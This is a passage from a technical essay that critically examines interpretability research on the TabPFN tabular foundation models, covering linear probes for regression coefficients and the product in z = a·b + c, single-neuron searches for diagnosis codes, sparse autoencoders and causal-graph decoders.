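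E[α·αxᵢ] − E[α]·E[αxᵢ] = E[α²]·E[xᵢ] − E[α]²·E[xᵢ] = 0.

No weighted sum of the labels predicts α on new tables, and adding the x-values to the sum doesn't help. A linear probe on the long vector would succeed if TabPFN v2 encoded an estimate of α the same way in every row's tokens, but would fail if the information lay in the relation between x and z across many rows. Averaging the activations over all rows of a table before training the probe would remove the dependence on row order and cut the number of weights from 38,400 to 384. The probe could still detect only an estimate that remains after averaging, but a failure would then be evidence against such an estimate.

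The random vectors that TabPFN v2 adds to each column's tokens create a further difficulty. Ye and colleagues describe them as constant within a dataset but different across datasets. Suppose the network marks α as belonging to x by writing it along a direction that depends on x's random vector. In the merged table, x has only one such vector, so a probe can learn the direction. Across separate tables the direction changes, so the probe fails even though the network follows the same rule each time. The experimenter can check this by giving x the same random vector in every table. If the probe then worked, the experimenter could conclude that the encoding depends on the column's vector in a regular way, rather than being new for every fit.

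### What standardised labels hide

TabPFN v2 also never receives the coefficients' overall scale. Hollmann and colleagues state that the software standardises regression labels, just as it normalises columns, and reverses the step after the prediction. *The Standardization Trap* (Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan, 2026) describes the same procedure in the public packages of five newer models, including TabPFN-3. The paper is about a different problem with standardisation, which arises when researchers differentiate a prediction with respect to the labels, but the procedure also directly affects coefficient probes.

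Let x and y be independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the label is z = 2x + y, its standard deviation is √(2² + 1²) = 2.236, and the standardised coefficients are 2/2.236 = 0.894 and 1/2.236 = 0.447. If z = 4x + 2y, the standard deviation is 4.472, and the standardised coefficients are the same. A row with x = 1 and y = −1 has the label 1 in the first table and 2 in the second, but the network receives 0.447 in both cases. If the two tables have the same x and y values, the network receives identical inputs, so no probe can be used to determine from the activations which coefficients produced the labels.

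In general, the two standardised coefficients are α/√(α² + β²) and β/√(α² + β²). Their squares add up to 1, so they contain only one free number, the angle of the pair (α, β). A probe for the original α has to guess the missing length. How much this costs depends on how the experimenter chose the coefficients:

- If α and β are independent standard normal variables, the angle explains at most π/4 of the variance of α, so the highest possible R² is 0.79.
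- If both are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest possible R² is 5/9, or 0.56.

Standardisation can therefore explain a mediocre score but not a complete failure. Its effect is also easy to avoid by training the probe to predict the standardised coefficients.

The merged table largely avoids the problem because the software standardises all its labels together. If half the rows have coefficients (2, 1) and half have (4, 2), the common standard deviation is √((5 + 20)/2) = 3.536. Dividing the coefficients by this gives (0.566, 0.283) and (1.131, 0.566), which the network can distinguish.

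So the two experiments differ in much more than whether the coefficients come from one fit or many. The merged-table experiment also uses one set of column vectors, one scale for all labels, and a probe that reads one row at a time. Any of these could explain why the probe worked there and not on separate tables. A fairer test across tables would fix the column vectors, average the activations over rows, use the standardised coefficients as targets, and hold out whole tables. The experimenter would also have to switch off the power transform that the default software can apply to regression labels. This nonlinear rescaling makes the label distribution more bell-shaped, but the relation between z and the columns is then generally no longer linear, so α and β no longer describe it.

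### The product in z = a·b + c

For their second type of quantity, Gupta and colleagues asked whether TabPFN v2 computes the product a·b before adding c in the formula z = a·b + c. They ran the model on one table generated from this formula and trained a linear probe to predict a·b from a row's activations. R² rose sharply at layer 6. In their account, the product is highly recoverable in the middle layers and fades as the model constructs the final answer. They interpret this as a hierarchical computation that follows the order of operations. They saw the same pattern with another expression.

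The rise at layer 6 rules out the possibility that a weighted sum of the raw inputs could already predict a·b, because the probe would then have done well from the beginning. However, Gupta and colleagues report no score for an untrained network with the same architecture or for a decoy such as a·c. Random weights can also make products decodable, so the layer curve alone can't establish that the model learned to compute a·b.

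Gupta and colleagues also trained probes on the answer token alone, and from layer 5 onwards these probes could recover a, b, c and a·b. They suggest that TabPFN v2 copies the inputs into the answer token and stores them in different directions. Some copying is unavoidable, since the model reads its prediction from this token and can't predict z without information about the query row's values.

This result does not fit easily with the layer-6 rise, because a probe trained on all the tokens of a row, including the answer token, should decode a·b at least as early as a probe trained on the answer token alone. The larger probe may have overfitted, or its input may not have included the answer token. The paper gives the input size as the number of columns times the token width, which accounts only for the column tokens. If the answer token was left out, the product would become decodable in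 the answer token first and in the column tokens one layer later. That order is hard to reconcile with a computation that builds the product from a and b and then passes it to the answer.

### When the answer becomes readable

Gupta and colleagues used two methods to find where the answer z appears. A linear probe on the answer token reached a very high R² at layer 5. They also used the logit lens, a technique from language model research that feeds an intermediate layer's activation directly into the model's final output stage, skipping the remaining layers. If the result is close to the final prediction, the activation is already in the form the output stage requires. With the logit lens, they found that the answer was close to the true value only around layer 8, and they describe layer 7 as the critical one.

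The probe may find the answer earlier because it learns separate weights for each layer, whereas the output stage's fixed weights suit the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that TabPFN v2 has solved these simple tasks by layer 5 and uses the next layers to convert the solution into the right format. They call this a degree of computational inefficiency.

For a single table with a linear formula, the probe's early success would be much weaker evidence that TabPFN v2 has computed the answer. If z = 2x + y in every row and the answer token contains copies of x and y, the probe can calculate z itself by learning weights of 2 for x and 1 for y from its own training data. The answer would then be decodable as soon as the model had copied the inputs, even if it had not yet used any context labels. The logit lens doesn't have this weakness because it isn't trained on the table in question.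 For linear tasks, layers 7 and 8 are therefore the better estimate of when the model has an answer.

The formula z = a·b + c is a stricter test because a weighted sum of the inputs can reproduce c but not a·b. If a, b and c are independent standard normal variables, a·b and c each contribute half the variance of z, so the best weighted sum has an R² of 1/2. A very high R² at layer 5 therefore means that the answer token contains more than copies of the inputs, either z itself or a quantity from which z follows. This is the most informative result in the study, although it too lacks a comparison with an untrained network.

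For regression, the last activation in TabPFN v2 has to specify a whole probability distribution, although Gupta and colleagues describe the output as a single number and write the logit lens as one matrix applied to the activation. The last activation need not be a linear function of the distribution's mean, which may be why the answer probe loses accuracy at the last layer. Gupta and colleagues call this drop expected.

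The paper says that the product a·b fades as the model constructs the final output. But the plotted scores for the coefficients, the inputs, the product and the answer all fall at the last layer. Since the answer's score also falls, the decline of a·b doesn't show that the model replaces an intermediate result with the final one.

### Getting the product by subtraction

Later work already treats the intermediate product as an established finding. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, cite the study as showing that the hidden layers of TabPFN encode partial products of an arithmetic target. However, the probe may owe its success to the subtraction described earlier:

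a·b = z − c.

Gupta and colleagues don't consider this possibility, but their own probes show that both quantities are linearly decodable from the answer token at layer 5. Let w₁ be the weights of a successful probe for z and w₂ the weights of a successful probe for c. Then w₁ − w₂ is a successful probe for a·b, because

(w₁ − w₂)·h = w₁·h − w₂·h ≈ z − c = a·b.

Subtracting the probe for c from the probe for z also combines their errors, but the loss of accuracy is small. If a, b and c are again independent standard normal variables and both probes have an R² of 0.99, the mean squared errors are 0.02 for z and 0.01 for c. If the errors are uncorrelated, the combined probe has a mean squared error of 0.03 and an R² of 0.97 for the product. In the worst case, where the errors fully reinforce each other, R² is still 0.94.

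A model that only averages the labels of similar context rows would pass the same test. For a query row with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0.5, the average might be close to the true label of 2.5. If the answer token also contained a copy of c, a linear probe would subtract it and output about 2, the product of a and b, even though the model never computed that product. The product will be linearly decodable in any accurate model that holds its answer in linear form and still has c available at that point, however it reached the answer.

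We can calculate in advance how well a linear probe could recover the product a·b from z and c. With standard normal inputs, the covariance between a·b and z is 1, the variance of a·b is 1 and the variance of z is 2. A probe with access only to z would therefore estimate a·b as half of z and reach an R² of 1²/(1 × 2) = 0.5. Adding c raises R² to 1. If the model kept z but discarded c once it no longer needed it, R² for the product would fall from 1 towards 0.5 in the later layers. We would therefore expect this decline whether or not the model had carried out an ordered calculation.

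A probe for z could also get its answer by adding a·b and c, if the model had stored those separately, so its success at layer 5 doesn't prove that TabPFN v2 computes z before the product. Once c is decodable, success with a linear probe for either a·b or z guarantees success for the other. The order of computation would show only in a layer where a·b was decodable and z was not, which can't happen while c is decodable from the same activations. Gupta and colleagues report no such layer. In their results, z is decodable in the answer token starting at layer 5, no later than the first good score for the product.

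Experimenters could learn more from the existing formula by removing the directions for z and c from the activations before training the probe for a·b. If the model stored the product only as the difference between z and c, the probe should then fail. A high score would suggest that the product has its own direction. Intervening on the activations would be a more direct test, and *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* applies activation patching to the same formula.

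### A formula that subtraction cannot solve

The more thorough remedy is to choose a formula in which the intermediate quantity isn't a weighted sum of the answer and the inputs. One candidate, which doesn't come from the study, is

z = exp(a·b) + c.

Computing a·b would still be useful to the model, but now a·b = ln(z − c). A linear probe with access to z and c can therefore recover exp(a·b) exactly but can only approximate a·b.

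The accuracy of the straight line depends on the range of the inputs. If a and b are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the product is small and exp(a·b) is close to 1 + a·b. A linear probe on z and c would then reach an R² of 0.94 for the product, and the new formula would hardly improve on the old one. If a and b are spread evenly between −√3 and √3, giving them a variance of 1, the R² falls to 0.64. Standard normal inputs would be a poor choice because exp(a·b) would have infinite variance and a few enormous labels would dominate the table.

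With the wider inputs, an R² clearly above 0.64 could not come from a linear combination of z and c alone. If the model computed the product first, the score should exceed 0.64 in a layer where z is still poorly decodable. The power transform of the labels would have to be turned off, since it could partly undo the exponential and bring the answer closer to a linear function of a·b. The untrained network would still be needed for comparison, because a layer with many nonlinear functions of its inputs can approximate a logarithm as well as a product.

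### Deeper probes and the claim of linear encoding

Gupta and colleagues also trained probes with progressively more hidden layers for the coefficients in the merged table and for the intermediate products. R² decreased as the probes became deeper. They take this as evidence that TabPFN v2 encodes both quantities linearly.

The inference doesn't hold. A deeper probe can do everything that a linear probe can. With the common activation function max(t, 0), for instance, a hidden layer can pass a number through unchanged by using two units, since

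t = max(t, 0) − max(−t, 0).

For t = −3, this is 0 − 3 = −3. The best possible deeper probe is therefore at least as good as the best linear one, no matter how the network encodes the quantity. If the deeper probe scores lower, either the optimiser failed to find good weights or the probe fitted accidental patterns in its training data. Such overfitting is likely in an experiment of this size. With 384 activations as input, a linear probe has 385 parameters and a probe with one hidden layer of 100 units has 38,601.

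The same decline can occur when part of the encoding is nonlinear. Suppose a quantity equals h₁ + 0.5(h₂² − 1), where h₁ and h₂ are independent standard normal activations. The linear term has a variance of 1 and the quadratic term 0.5, so a linear probe can reach an R² of at most 0.67. A deeper probe could reach 1 with enough data, but with a few hundred rows and 382 irrelevant activations, it could easily overfit and score below 0.67. A researcher who saw only this decline would conclude that the encoding was linear, even though no linear probe could explain a third of the variance.

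The linear probe's high score on held-out data supports the claim that the product is linearly decodable. The comparison with deeper probes adds no further support. Linear decodability also does not identify what information the probe uses. In the merged table, a linear probe that looks up signatures scores high and leaves deeper probes no room to improve, just as a linear probe for the coefficients would.

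## Single neurons and medical diagnosis codes

A linear probe can combine hundreds of activations into a quantity that the network never computed, but a search that examines one activation at a time can't. In January 2026, Knauer and Rodner searched TabPFN v2 this way for neurons that respond to a single medical diagnosis. Neuroscientists call a cell that responds to only one concept a "grandmother cell". In this study, a neuron is one of the 192 numbers in the activation vector at a particular layer, so the 12 layers contain 2,304 neurons.

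The data came from emergency department visits at one hospital between 2011 and 2019. TabPFN received 64 columns, including patient history, vital signs and the main complaint on arrival. It predicted four outcomes: death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, a "critical outcome" (either of these), and admission to hospital. Its AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.88.

The concepts were the diagnosis codes that the hospital recorded for each visit, which were not input columns. The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which has several levels of detail. For example, R570 stands for cardiogenic shock, R57 for shock, and R for signs and symptoms in general. The dataset had 5,684 codes at the most detailed level, 1,239 at the middle level and 24 at the top.

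### Mutual information, surprisal and selectivity

Knauer and Rodner measured the association between a neuron and a code by their mutual information,

I(a, b) = Σ p(a, b) ln[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where a is the neuron's activation and b records whether the visit has the code. The sum runs over all combinations of values, with an integral over a if the activation is continuous. Suppose half of all visits have a code, a neuron is "high" in half of all visits, and the two agree in 80% of visits. The mutual information is then 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.19. It would be 0 if the neuron and the code were independent, and ln 2 = 0.69 if they always agreed.

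The next step replaces this number with a rank. For each code, Knauer and Rodner order all N neurons by mutual information. A neuron in position r receives the score

surprisal = −ln(r/N).

The neuron ranked first of 2,304 has a surprisal of ln 2,304 = 7.74, and the neuron ranked last has a surprisal of 0. Unless several neurons tie for first, every code has a neuron with a surprisal of 7.74, even if no neuron carries much information about that code. The same would happen in an untrained network. A high surprisal therefore shows only that a neuron is more informative about a code than most other neurons, and it may still carry little information.

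Selectivity is the share of a neuron's total surprisal that belongs to one code:

selectivity(i, j) = surprisal(i, j) / Σ_c surprisal(i, c).

A neuron with the same rank for all 24 top-level codes has a selectivity of 1/24, or about 0.04, for each. A neuron can have a selectivity of 1 for a code only if it ranks last for all the others.

For each prediction task, Knauer and Rodner rescaled both scores and picked the neuron-code pair with the highest sum. The ranks below follow from the published surprisals.

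| Predicted outcome | Neuron | Layer | Code | Rank for this code | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | 113 | 12 | Q, congenital malformations | 5th | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Admission to hospital | 49 | 8 | V, transport accidents | 7th | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | 78 | 9 | V, transport accidents | 7th | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | 62 | 1 | V, transport accidents | 1st | 0.30 | 1.00 |

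Two of the four pairs were statistically significant. Most neurons had no marked preference for any code, and the highest selectivity in the search was 0.73. Knauer and Rodner therefore say they did not find a grandmother cell, but they conclude that interpretable neurons can emerge naturally in such models and that a simple search can sometimes find them.

The paper also reports that its search beat two methods based on linear probes. The search could not have done worse than them, because it scores every possible pair, including any pair the other methods choose.

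### What the p-values test

The significance test assumes that a neuron's ranks for different codes are random and independent. With C codes, the probability that a neuron reaches a selectivity of at least s for a given code is (1 − s)^(C−1). For neuron 113, with s = 0.73 and C = 24, this is 0.27²³, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Because a search over many pairs will produce extreme values by chance, Knauer and Rodner multiply this probability by 2NC, for two scores per pair of N neurons and C codes. The published p-values fit a correction that uses all 5,684 detailed codes for C, which makes the factor about 26 million and the corrected p-value about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

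Surprisal can never make a pair significant in this test. The smallest p-value it can contribute is 1/N, for the top-ranked neuron, and multiplying this by 2NC gives 2C, which is far above 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity alone effectively determines significance. They also list the independence assumption as a limitation, because neurons in connected layers and codes in a hierarchy depend on one another.

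Neuron 113 shows why this assumption matters. Its surprisal for congenital malformations is 6.13, which is 73% of its total of 8.4. The other 23 codes contribute only 2.3, an average of about 0.1 each, and a surprisal of 0.1 corresponds to rank 2,085 out of 2,304. If the ranks were random, those 23 codes would contribute about 23 in total, and a neuron ranked fifth for one code would have a selectivity of only about 0.21. Neuron 113's selectivity is high mainly because its surprisal for the other codes is so low.

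A neuron that carries little information about patients tends to rank low for nearly every code. Suppose such a neuron is in the bottom tenth for 23 codes and ranks fifth for the last one by luck. Its selectivity would be about 0.84, higher than that of neuron 113. If one code's ranking were pure noise, there would be a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one of its top five neurons came from this bottom tenth.

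Rankings for rare codes are most likely to be noisy. If a code shifts a neuron's activation by a small amount, δ standard deviations, the mutual information is about p(1 − p)δ²/2, where p is the share of visits with the code. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations gives 0.0008 for a code found in 20% of visits, but only 0.000005 for a code found in 0.1%. In a sample of 88,000 visits, about the size of the test set, chance alone typically produces an apparent mutual information of 0.000006. Knauer and Rodner don't report how many visits had a Q or V code, so it is hard to tell how much noise affected these two rankings.

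### Do the same neurons win in similar tasks?

Code V (transport accidents) is paired with neuron 49 in layer 8, neuron 78 in layer 9 or neuron 62 in layer 1, depending on the outcome that TabPFN predicts. The weights and columns were the same each time, and only the context rows and their labels differed. If TabPFN had a dedicated neuron for transport accidents, code V should have been paired with that neuron each time.

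The results for intensive care and the critical outcome are especially hard to reconcile. Every transfer to intensive care within 12 hours is also a critical outcome. The training sets had 2,712 visits for intensive care and 2,948 for the critical outcome, so if each was half positive, transfers made up about 92% of the critical outcomes. Yet the best pair has a p-value of 0.0000021 in one task and 1.00 in the other. If Knauer and Rodner rescaled the scores over all pairs, a pair with neuron 113's scores would have beaten the critical-outcome winner, so apparently no such pair existed in that task.

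Knauer and Rodner suggest that the tasks differ because death depends on many interacting factors, while referral policies largely determine admission and transfer to intensive care. This may explain the result for death in hospital, but not the result for the critical outcome, which consists mostly of transfers.

### How much the columns reveal about the diagnosis

TabPFN gets all its information about a diagnosis from the 64 columns and the labels. Knauer and Rodner list the three columns most closely associated with each neuron when the code is present. For neuron 49, these are hospital stays in the past three months, oxygen saturation and the urgency score given on arrival. Knauer and Rodner suggest that the neuron may combine signs of a chest injury from a traffic accident. But people in traffic accidents may also have fewer recent hospital stays than other emergency patients. A neuron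 that tracked recent stays would then be associated with code V without encoding anything about accidents or injuries.

Knauer and Rodner don't report whether a single column, or a weighted sum of a few columns, has as much mutual information with code V as neuron 49 does. They also don't report a comparison with an untrained network.

The way hospital stays are coded makes the comparison with the raw columns more important. According to *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026), which uses related data from the same collection, a stay's codes often include some copied from past stays or added for billing. Columns that describe a patient's history can predict copied codes without any information about the current illness.

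### A second search with a better test

*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, April 2026) presented an interactive tool for such searches and changed several parts of the method. The association score is now normalised mutual information itself, on a scale from 0 to 1, so ranking first no longer guarantees a high score. Selectivity is one code's share of the neuron's summed mutual information.

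The new significance test is also better. It repeatedly shuffles the visits' sets of codes among the patients, recalculates the scores, and counts how often they match the real result. Each set stays together, so the test preserves the dependence between related codes. The tool also drops codes with fewer than 100 occurrences, which leaves 354 of the detailed codes, 282 at the middle level and all 24 at the top.

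Knauer and colleagues applied the tool to a newer TabPFN, which has 24 layers of 192 neurons, or 4,608 neurons in total. They used the same four tasks but removed training patients who also appeared in the test set. Fewer than 1% of the neurons, at most 46, were significantly associated with specific codes. The most frequent codes in the best pairs are now F (mental and behavioural disorders) and F32 (depressive episode), followed by codes for cancer, obesity, heart failure and others. Neither Q nor V appears in these pairs.

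The two searches differ in model, score and data, so the second doesn't directly test the first. Still, the two significant findings from January did not reappear under a better test. One result is more stable than before, because intensive care and the critical outcome now give the same two codes, F and F32.

The new test does not solve the raw-input problem. Its null hypothesis is that activations and codes are independent, and any neuron that varies with age or heart rate can violate this, even in a network with random weights. A significant result therefore shows a real association between the neuron and the code, but TabPFN may not have learned that association.

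In Knauer and colleagues' study, neuron 162 in the first layer (layer 0) is associated with E87, a group of fluid and electrolyte disorders. One input column already records fluid and electrolyte disorders, but it also includes E86 (volume depletion), and the neuron is less closely associated with that code. Knauer and colleagues see this as consistent with the model separating the conditions within the column. Other columns could also produce the difference if patients with E86 and E87 differ in age or vital signs.

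Neuron 145 in layer 22 is associated with diseases of the circulatory system. Irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure are among the four columns most closely linked to its activations. A weighted sum of these two columns would also be associated with circulatory disease.

Neither study changed a neuron's activation, so neither shows that TabPFN uses these neurons for its predictions. A researcher could test neuron 113 by replacing its activation with its average and checking whether predictions change more for patients with congenital malformations than for similar patients without them. Knauer and colleagues mention steering as a future way to reduce the influence of neurons linked to bias.

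### Why single neurons may be the wrong unit

A network can encode a concept cleanly even if no neuron responds to that concept alone. Suppose two features have the values f₁ and f₂, and two neurons hold

n₁ = f₁ + f₂ and n₂ = f₁ − f₂.

Both neurons respond to both features, so a search over single neurons would find low selectivity. But (n₁ + n₂)/2 equals f₁, and (n₁ − n₂)/2 equals f₂. Each feature therefore has its own direction in activation space, and the two directions are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons.

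A second possibility is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the features' directions must then overlap, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others. Superposition works well if features are sparse, meaning few are active at once.

In the simplest case of superposition, two features share one number. Suppose both are zero or positive, and the network stores h = f₁ − f₂. Then h is 3 when f₁ is 3 and f₂ is 0, and −2 when f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 2. A decoder that returns max(h, 0) for the first feature and max(−h, 0) for the second recovers both exactly unless both are active. If the features are independent and have equal variance, a linear decoder can explain at most half the variance of each, however sparse they are. Superposition could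 therefore cause a linear probe to miss features, as well as a search over single neurons.

TabPFN v2 has 192 numbers per token, so it could not give each of the 5,684 detailed codes a separate direction at right angles to all the others. It may not need thousands of directions, because its input has only 64 columns and nothing in its training refers to ICD codes. Low selectivity does not show that the model uses superposition, that is, represents more features than it has dimensions, because neurons also respond to several features when the feature directions are rotated relative to the neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis even for large language models.

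### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that searches for feature directions without a list of concepts. It converts an activation h into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs h from them:

z = max(0, Wh + c), ĥ = b + Σ zₖdₖ.

Each dₖ is a learned direction, and zₖ measures how strongly it is present. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣzₖ, where the second term keeps most of the zₖ at zero. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest zₖ. A researcher then examines the inputs that activate each direction and looks for a description that fits them.

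No published study appears to have applied a sparse autoencoder to TabPFN or any other tabular foundation model. The closest work concerns other kinds of data. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* examines a transformer trained on sequences of events in hospital records. It reports that the model organises diseases differently from the ICD, although some features match known syndromes. If TabPFN also groups patients in ways that don't match ICD codes, a search for features that match those codes could miss others that a doctor would recognise.

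In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) build a sparse autoencoder into a small network for tabular data, which they train separately for each dataset. They train the network first, then fit the autoencoder to its last hidden layer, then adjust the output weights so that predictions depend only on the autoencoder's features. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features, so the model certainly uses them.

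Elhadri and colleagues describe a feature by searching for a simple rule that covers the training rows that activate it strongly. On a dataset about income, one feature received the rule "capital gain above 34,569", which covered 153 of its 212 rows. Another received "not married, at most 37.5 years old, and education level below 12", which covered 61% of its rows. Across the features they list for this dataset, the rules cover between 24% and 82% of the rows, so the descriptions are often incomplete. A single prediction involves about 3 features on average for spam detection, but 115 for a dataset on forest cover. The model's F1 score on the income data was 0.795, compared with 0.796 for the ordinary network and 0.815 for the boosted-tree method XGBoost.

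This approach doesn't transfer directly to TabPFN, which receives different columns in every table. A network trained on one dataset always receives capital gain in the same column, so a feature can represent a threshold on it. A sparse autoencoder trained on TabPFN's activations across many tables would have to find features that describe relations in the data, and a rule about named columns could describe such a feature only within one table.

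### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

Searching all neurons always gives the same result for the same activations, but a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can learn different features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites an earlier finding that only about 30% of features recurred between runs on one language model. In the paper's own experiments, the features that mattered most to a language model were often the least reproducible. In five models, 47% to 63% of all features recurred in another run, but only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important ones did.

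They trace this to a single direction that accounts for most of the variation in the activations. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and the autoencoder has to reconstruct (2, 0). One run may learn (1, 0) and use it with weight 2. Another may learn (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and a third may learn (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3). Both pairs also add up to exactly (2, 0). Removing one feature from such a pair leaves a vector that points in the wrong direction, which damages the model's output and makes the feature look important.

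When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models, but the rate across all features stayed between 44% and 68%. Nobody has checked whether TabPFN's activations have a similar dominant direction.

An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations accurately without learning reproducible features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on activations from 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was often nearly as good with far less data. But for one language model, only 2% of features strictly matched those of the large run after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their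 random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a less pessimistic reading. In their experiments, features that change between runs individually have little effect, and they lie in groups of directions that recur across runs. Different runs seem to divide the same region of the activation space in different ways. If this also holds for tabular models, two runs might produce different features for heart failure that still lie within the same small set of directions.

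## Causal graphs decoded from TabPFN v2

Every table in TabPFN v2's pre-training came from a structural causal model, so each one had a true causal graph, although the network never had to output it. The network might have learned to infer these graphs and use them to predict labels. In *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?*, Swelam and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to predict the graph from TabPFN v2's activations. They conclude that the activations contain causal information, mostly in the middle layers.

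### Why data often leave the direction open

Suppose age raises blood pressure and blood pressure raises a risk score, with no other links. The causal graph is age → blood pressure → risk. Its adjacency matrix has a 1 wherever the variable on the left directly causes the variable at the top:

| | Age | Blood pressure | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blood pressure | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |

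With f variables there are f(f − 1) possible arrows, which is 6 here and 380 for 20 variables.

Suppose also that all effects are linear, all variables are normally distributed, and the correlations are 0.6 between age and blood pressure and 0.5 between blood pressure and risk. The chain then implies a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 between age and risk. The reversed chain, risk → blood pressure → age, implies the same three correlations, as does a graph in which blood pressure causes both age and risk. For standardised normal variables, the correlations fix the whole distribution, so these three graphs cannot be distinguished with any number of rows and are called Markov equivalent. Only a graph in which age and risk both cause blood pressure could be distinguished from these three, because it implies a correlation of 0 between age and risk.

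An experiment can determine the causal direction. If a researcher sets blood pressure at random for some patients, risk still depends on blood pressure in the original chain, but age does not. In the reversed chain, age depends on blood pressure and risk does not. Under further assumptions, nonlinear effects or non-normal noise can reveal a direction without an experiment.

Training on ordinary prediction does little to teach a network which way the causal arrows point, because equivalent graphs lead to the same predictions for new patients from the same population. *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with TabPFN-CFM, a network trained to make predictions with or without the true graph as an extra input. With 1,024 context rows, adding the graph reduced the mean squared error of predictions about interventions from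 0.578 to 0.551, but the error of ordinary predictions stayed at 0.433. The graph made no difference to ordinary predictions with 32 context rows either. TabPFN v2 was trained only on ordinary prediction, so it could have become accurate without learning the direction of the arrows.

### A decoder with 3.6 million parameters

Swelam and colleagues froze TabPFN v2 and gave it synthetic tables in which each token held a variable's value in one row and a numeric flag for whether an intervention had set that value. They describe using one token per variable in each row and no separate label, so the setup differs from ordinary prediction.

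The decoder starts with 30 learned vectors for each variable. Over four attention layers, these vectors collect information from TabPFN's tokens, both across variables and across rows. The decoder summarises each variable's 30 vectors by their maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation, and then computes two vectors from the summary: vᵢ for variable i as a cause, and uᵢ for variable i as an effect. The probability of an arrow from i to j is

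p(i → j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−vᵢ·uⱼ)).

With only one vector per variable, the two directions would always have the same probability.

The decoder learned from 3.2 million tables and their true graphs, over 100,000 training steps of 32 tables each. Each table had 4 to 20 variables and 200 rows. In three quarters of the tables, half the rows came from interventions on a single variable. The decoder has 3.6 million learnable parameters, while the frozen part of the system has 2.4 million parameters and a linear probe on one TabPFN token has 193.

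Swelam and colleagues tested the decoder on 500 tables, each with 5 to 20 variables, 300 ordinary rows and 300 interventional rows. They compared it with AVICI, a network trained specifically to infer causal graphs, and with three statistical methods, GIES, IGSP and DCDI. DCDI was so slow that they ran it on only 50 tables. They measured AUROC, which is the probability that a true arrow scores higher than an absent one, and average precision. To calculate average precision, one goes down the ranked list of possible arrows, notes the share of correct arrows so far at each true arrow, and averages these shares. If a graph's two true arrows rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75.

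The decoder came close to AVICI on AUROC and beat the statistical methods on both measures. Swelam and colleagues present these results in charts without exact values. Average precision fell as the number of variables grew, and they infer from this that TabPFN struggles to identify the correct relations among many possible ones.

Part of this decline comes from the measure. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of possible arrows that are real. In graphs with one arrow per variable, that share is 5/20 = 0.25 for 5 variables and 20/380 = 0.05 for 20, whereas the AUROC of a random ranking is always 0.5. But AVICI declined less under the same change in difficulty, so the measure can't account for all of the decoder's decline. The decoder declined most on dense graphs with arrows spread over many variables. Swelam and colleagues suggest that TabPFN's pre-training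 is responsible because it rewards gathering information about one target, not about every pair of columns.

The decoder's win over the statistical methods is less impressive than it looks, because the decoder had trained on millions of graphs from the same data-generating pipeline and the statistical methods had not. Rankings of these methods also vary with the test tables. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, AVICI did better than the classical PC method on one set of tables (AUROC of 0.703 versus 0.651) and worse on another (0.623 versus 0.685). Both sets had hidden variables, which Swelam and colleagues excluded.

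### How much the decoder infers for itself

A decoder this large could learn to infer graphs from the raw data, as AVICI does. Swelam and colleagues therefore trained it on three other inputs: activations from a TabPFN with random weights, the tokens before they enter TabPFN's layers, and activations from a TabPFN fine-tuned to classify badly. The decoder had the highest average precision when it used activations from the normal pre-trained network. They conclude that pre-training encodes interactions between columns that align with causal relationships.

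The studies of coefficients and diagnosis codes lacked this comparison with random weights. The comparison is good evidence that TabPFN's training contributes something to the decoder's success, but it doesn't show that the contribution is a causal graph.

Suppose that, for the three variables above, the frozen network encoded only the correlations 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, separately for ordinary and interventional rows. A decoder could then calculate the partial correlation of age and risk, which is their correlation after accounting for blood pressure:

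(0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.

This rules out a direct arrow between age and risk. In the rows where an intervention set blood pressure, its correlation with age disappears but its correlation with risk remains, which gives the direction of both arrows. The decoder would output the correct graph even though the network had encoded only correlations. The decoder would also do better with these activations than with raw values, because it wouldn't have to learn to compute correlations first. The reported advantage of pre-training is therefore to be expected whether TabPFN encodes graphs or only ordinary statistical dependence.

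The decoder is especially likely to have worked out the direction of the arrows itself. TabPFN v2's pre-training never taught it that a column of zeros and ones could mark interventions, so the decoder must have learned what the flags mean. Swelam and colleagues report no separate score for direction, and all their test tables contained interventional rows. A test on purely observational tables, scored separately for links and directions, would show how much the results depend on the flags.

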